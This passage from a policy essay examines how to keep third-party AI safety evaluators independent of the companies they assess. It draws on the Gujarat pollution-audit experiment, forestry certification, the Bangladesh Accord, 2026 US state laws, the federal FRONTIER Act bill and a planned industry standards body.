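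Stricter separation could leave too few evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the pool of qualified people as small and overlapping heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes how evaluators should work, shows how small the pool is, since its authors include people from several likely evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI).

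The wider the ban on advisers acting as evaluators, the fewer evaluators companies can choose from. Suppose there are six competent organisations, and four companies each take advice from a different one. If advisers are barred only from evaluating the company they advised, each company still has five possible evaluators, but if they are barred from evaluating any company, all four companies must share the remaining two.

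Using separate organisations also doesn't prevent friendships or a shared outlook. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a warning that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks. An adviser and an evaluator with different employers could easily overlook the same problem.

An adviser who has never seen inside the company may also give worse advice. Karnofsky later judged some of the commitments that came out of his and METR's 2023 proposals unworkable. Someone who had spent six months examining Anthropic's security might have noticed the problems sooner. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to recommend changes in their published reviews, where other experts can disagree, and leave the drafting to someone else.

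### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

The strongest evidence on any of these arrangements comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year, but they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

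The researchers picked about half of the factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

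The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For particulates (fine dust and soot), they reported only 7% of factories as over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest people doing the work.

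The factories in the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made the biggest reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment more widely.

This is better evidence than anything in the certification record, because chance decided which factories got the new system. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. Another engineer could also repeat the auditors' measurements, but an AI evaluator's opinion on whether a model might be hiding its abilities is much harder to check. And honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator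 could punish factories, while nobody could have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model after a bad review by METR.

Credit ratings show the risk of letting companies choose who assesses them. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Forest owners' willingness to pay more for a lenient auditor is similar, but the consequences in finance were much worse.

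*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a system for AI close to Gujarat's. Companies would have to pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

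Payment would need to be compulsory because there are so few companies. If five companies each supplied a fifth of a voluntary fund, any one of them could cause a crisis by leaving. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, has a partial solution. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust it cannot revoke. Meta therefore can't punish the board by suddenly withdrawing that money, but the board will eventually need more from Meta.

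METR doesn't charge fees, so it has little need of a fund to replace them. It could use a fund to pay for the model access it now gets free, which would remove its most obvious financial dependence on the companies. The fund would also help organisations without METR's donors enter the field. Random assignment is less practical, because an expert in biological weapons may know little about whether a model is trying to deceive its developers. The administrator could instead rotate work among the few organisations qualified for each task.

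### Protecting publication and access

An evaluator with a right to publish is less likely to lose its access for doing so. Companies have moved in this direction. METR, for example, had better terms for its second review of Anthropic's August report. But redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's later assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and no outside body could decide whether the redactions were justified.

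The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create such a decision-maker. It would let a company redact only what was reasonably necessary for purposes such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and would require the company to describe and justify each redaction. The U.S. Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general, could ask an official in the Commerce Department to review the original text. The official would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper. The official might be too sympathetic to the company, and trade secrets are a broad category, but someone outside the company would still have read the redacted text.

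The bill would also require an evaluator to send each report to the government and the company at the same time. METR's first review of Anthropic contained many fewer objections when it was published than in its first version, largely because Anthropic had fixed its own report in the meantime. If the government had received that first version, the fixes would have been just as welcome and the original problems would have been on record.

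Companies can also withhold evidence before an evaluator writes anything. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be free to say they had too little evidence to judge. Having that option would be better than having to either agree or disagree with the company, because a company could no longer get a favourable verdict by withholding unfavourable evidence.

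None of this stops a company from ending the relationship after a harsh report. Meta's Oversight Board again has a useful rule, under which no one can end a board member's contract without the consent of separate trustees. An AI company could likewise require trustees' consent before ending an evaluator's access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might do this job, though outsiders would probably have more confidence in trustees with no other role in the company.

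### Equal votes, as in the FSC

The FSC's chambers stop the group with the most members from controlling the rules. If 600 companies and 200 environmental groups belonged, their chambers would still have equal weight, so one environmental group's vote would count as much as three companies' votes. Each chamber also divides its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A proposal must win a majority in every chamber, so companies can't weaken a rule over the environmental groups' objections.

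Companies can also use equal votes to block a stricter rule, but comparing the FSC's record with the palm oil scheme's suggests that equal votes help NGOs overall. Votes on the standard did much less to improve enforcement, because forest owners could still choose their auditors.

Similar chambers for AI might protect the companies, rather than civil society groups, from being outvoted. If four companies shared a standard with 40 groups, one company's vote would count as much as ten groups' votes. Civil society would still gain a great deal, because it has no vote today. Under such a system, for example, Anthropic could not have dropped its promise to pause without the consent of the other chambers.

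Speed is a bigger problem. The FSC's members hold their general assembly only every three years, and Anthropic went from version 1.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less time. A chamber system could work for questions that change slowly, such as how much risk is acceptable or who may act as an evaluator, while technical staff revised the tests. It would also give decisions about acceptable risk to people who can claim to represent others.

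A company has little commercial reason to give up this much control voluntarily. Retailers wanted wood with a credible label, but nobody has yet pushed AI companies as hard for something similar. Voting would also make the civil society groups partly responsible for the standard. WWF has shown that a founder can still challenge how a scheme applies its rules, but the groups that vote on an AI standard probably shouldn't also check compliance with it.

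### Reasons on the record

A company could publish the advice it received, state which parts it rejected and explain why. This would help an adviser whose name appears on a weak policy, since readers could see that the adviser had asked for something stronger. It would also let researchers measure influence. Van der Ven could count successful requests for weaker and stronger rules only because the standard-setters had published the comments and the later drafts. If Anthropic had done the same with METR's advice in 2023, researchers wouldn't have to guess which commitments came from METR.

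Publishing reasons can put pressure on a company, although van der Ven's results make clear that it doesn't oblige the company to accept good advice. The *FRONTIER Act*, for example, would give the largest developers 14 days to tell their evaluator what they would do about each assessment report. The evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the response was enough, and its opinion would go to the government. Large developers would also have to publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change to their safety framework.

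American officials have not always followed this approach. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans in August to release its framework for vetting advanced models. Only a select group of companies would know the details, so nobody else can tell what those companies asked for or whether they got it.

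This is the easiest of these arrangements for AI companies to adopt. It needs no new institution, works however often the policy changes and doesn't disqualify any of the few available experts. Some advice would have to stay private because it describes a security weakness. Advisers might also be less frank if the public could read their half-formed ideas, so a company might publish only their final recommendations.

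### Contracts, as in the Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and two international union federations responded by signing a legally binding contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided the chair. Engineers independent of the brands inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to ensure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

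If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. They brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. By the time the original agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards that the engineers first identified.

Four labour rights groups, including the Worker Rights Consortium, signed the Accord only as witnesses. They had helped bring about the agreement, but they didn't run the scheme and remained free to criticise it. This is one of the clearest examples of civil society organisations combining influence with independence.

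It is less clear how much the binding contract contributed. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce its terms. The Alliance also reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of the required repairs. Both figures are self-reported and may not measure the same thing. Both schemes also worked under intense public pressure after the disaster and competed with each other, so the Alliance might have done less without the Accord.

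A contract would address the complaint that an AI company can rewrite its voluntary promises whenever they become inconvenient. It would work best for promises that an arbitrator could easily check, such as giving an evaluator access for two years, letting it publish, or announcing a policy change 60 days ahead. A promise to keep the risk of catastrophe low would be harder to enforce than a promise to install a fire door. Compensation would also be little use after a catastrophe, so the arbitrator would need the power to act before a release. The Bangladesh cases took more than a year, while *Key Institutional Considerations* estimates that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months.

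Someone would also have to sign the contract on behalf of the public. The garment unions represented many of the people who worked in the dangerous buildings, but no organisation represents everyone at risk from AI. An evaluator such as METR could sign a contract protecting its own access and right to publish. A coalition of unions, consumer groups and safety organisations would be a more credible signatory to a broader contract than METR alone.

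### What the 2026 laws require

A law can bind companies that would never sign a contract. In 2026, several American states passed laws on "independent verification organisations", or verifiers, which are outside bodies that check AI systems against a set of requirements. The table compares the main state laws, as summarised in *Key Institutional Considerations*, with the federal bill.

| Law or bill | Status in October 2026 | Who must have an assessment | Rules on who may assess |
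|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Nobody | Verifiers must show a state agency their expertise, independence and methods, and need its approval by 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Nobody; pilot programme | The state may select up to five expert-led verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
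| Federal *FRONTIER Act* | Introduced in July | The largest developers, at least every six months | Verifiers need a federal licence and must show independence from the AI industry |

Illinois has gone furthest among the states by making audits mandatory. Its independence requirement concerns money, so an organisation that had helped to write a company's policy for free could presumably still audit that company. California regulates who may call itself a verifier but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Connecticut, a verified company may be able to use its verification as evidence in a civil case, which gives companies a reason to take part but also to prefer a lenient verifier.

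The federal bill is the most detailed. It would apply its toughest rules to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. Officials would write the detailed rules, so they could decide whether having advised on a company's framework, or accepting free model access, counts as a conflict.

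Each developer would still choose its own verifier from those with a licence, which is the main feature that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat. The bill discourages leniency in other ways. Officials could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. But the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence.

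The bill creates a small self-review problem of its own. A verifier would recommend corrections, judge whether the company's response was good enough and then assess the company again within six months. A verifier that had made a poor recommendation might be reluctant to admit it. Ordering a second opinion from a different verifier would help, if there were enough verifiers.

Most importantly, the bill addresses what would happen if a verifier thought a model was too dangerous and the company disagreed. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model's development or use. The verifier would still act as an expert witness, and an official answerable to elected politicians would decide. However, the verifier's regular assessments would still involve judging whether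 a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a question on which an organisation like METR has no special authority.

The bill had not become law by October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

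According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House did not go ahead with a draft executive order. The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. How it would enforce these standards was still undecided.

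It is also unclear who would govern it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese news article, relays the names the working group was discussing for chief executive, chair and science advisers. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the content of METR's 2023 proposal. Some of these people had not yet been approached.

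If Barnes took the job, METR's founder would be advising the body that certified auditors, and METR might need a certificate from that body. Her appointment could improve the standards but make METR's position more awkward. She could stay out of decisions about METR, or METR could get its certificate from someone else. Either would be easier to arrange before the authority opened than after a dispute.

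The companies do not appear to have announced who would pay for the authority. FINRA gets most of its income from the firms it oversees, so a body on the same model would presumably charge its members. But FINRA has protections that the AI authority might lack. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Without a supervisor, the new authority would find it very hard to punish one of its three founding members.

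In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the companies' related voluntary agreement with the White House a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Critics of the proposed authority worry that it could keep out competitors, especially developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download. The working group expected to leave Meta and many of those developers out of the first round of assessments, and had not settled who could join.

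The Sustainable Forestry Initiative suggests how such a body might develop, since the industry handed control to an independent board only after buyers demanded more than an advisory committee. AI companies face less pressure from buyers, so the authority could stay advisory for much longer unless a law or a large customer requires more. Civil society groups invited to join would have the most bargaining power before the launch, while the companies still needed respected members. Before agreeing to join, the groups could ask for votes, an independent fund for evaluators and the right to publish their disagreements.
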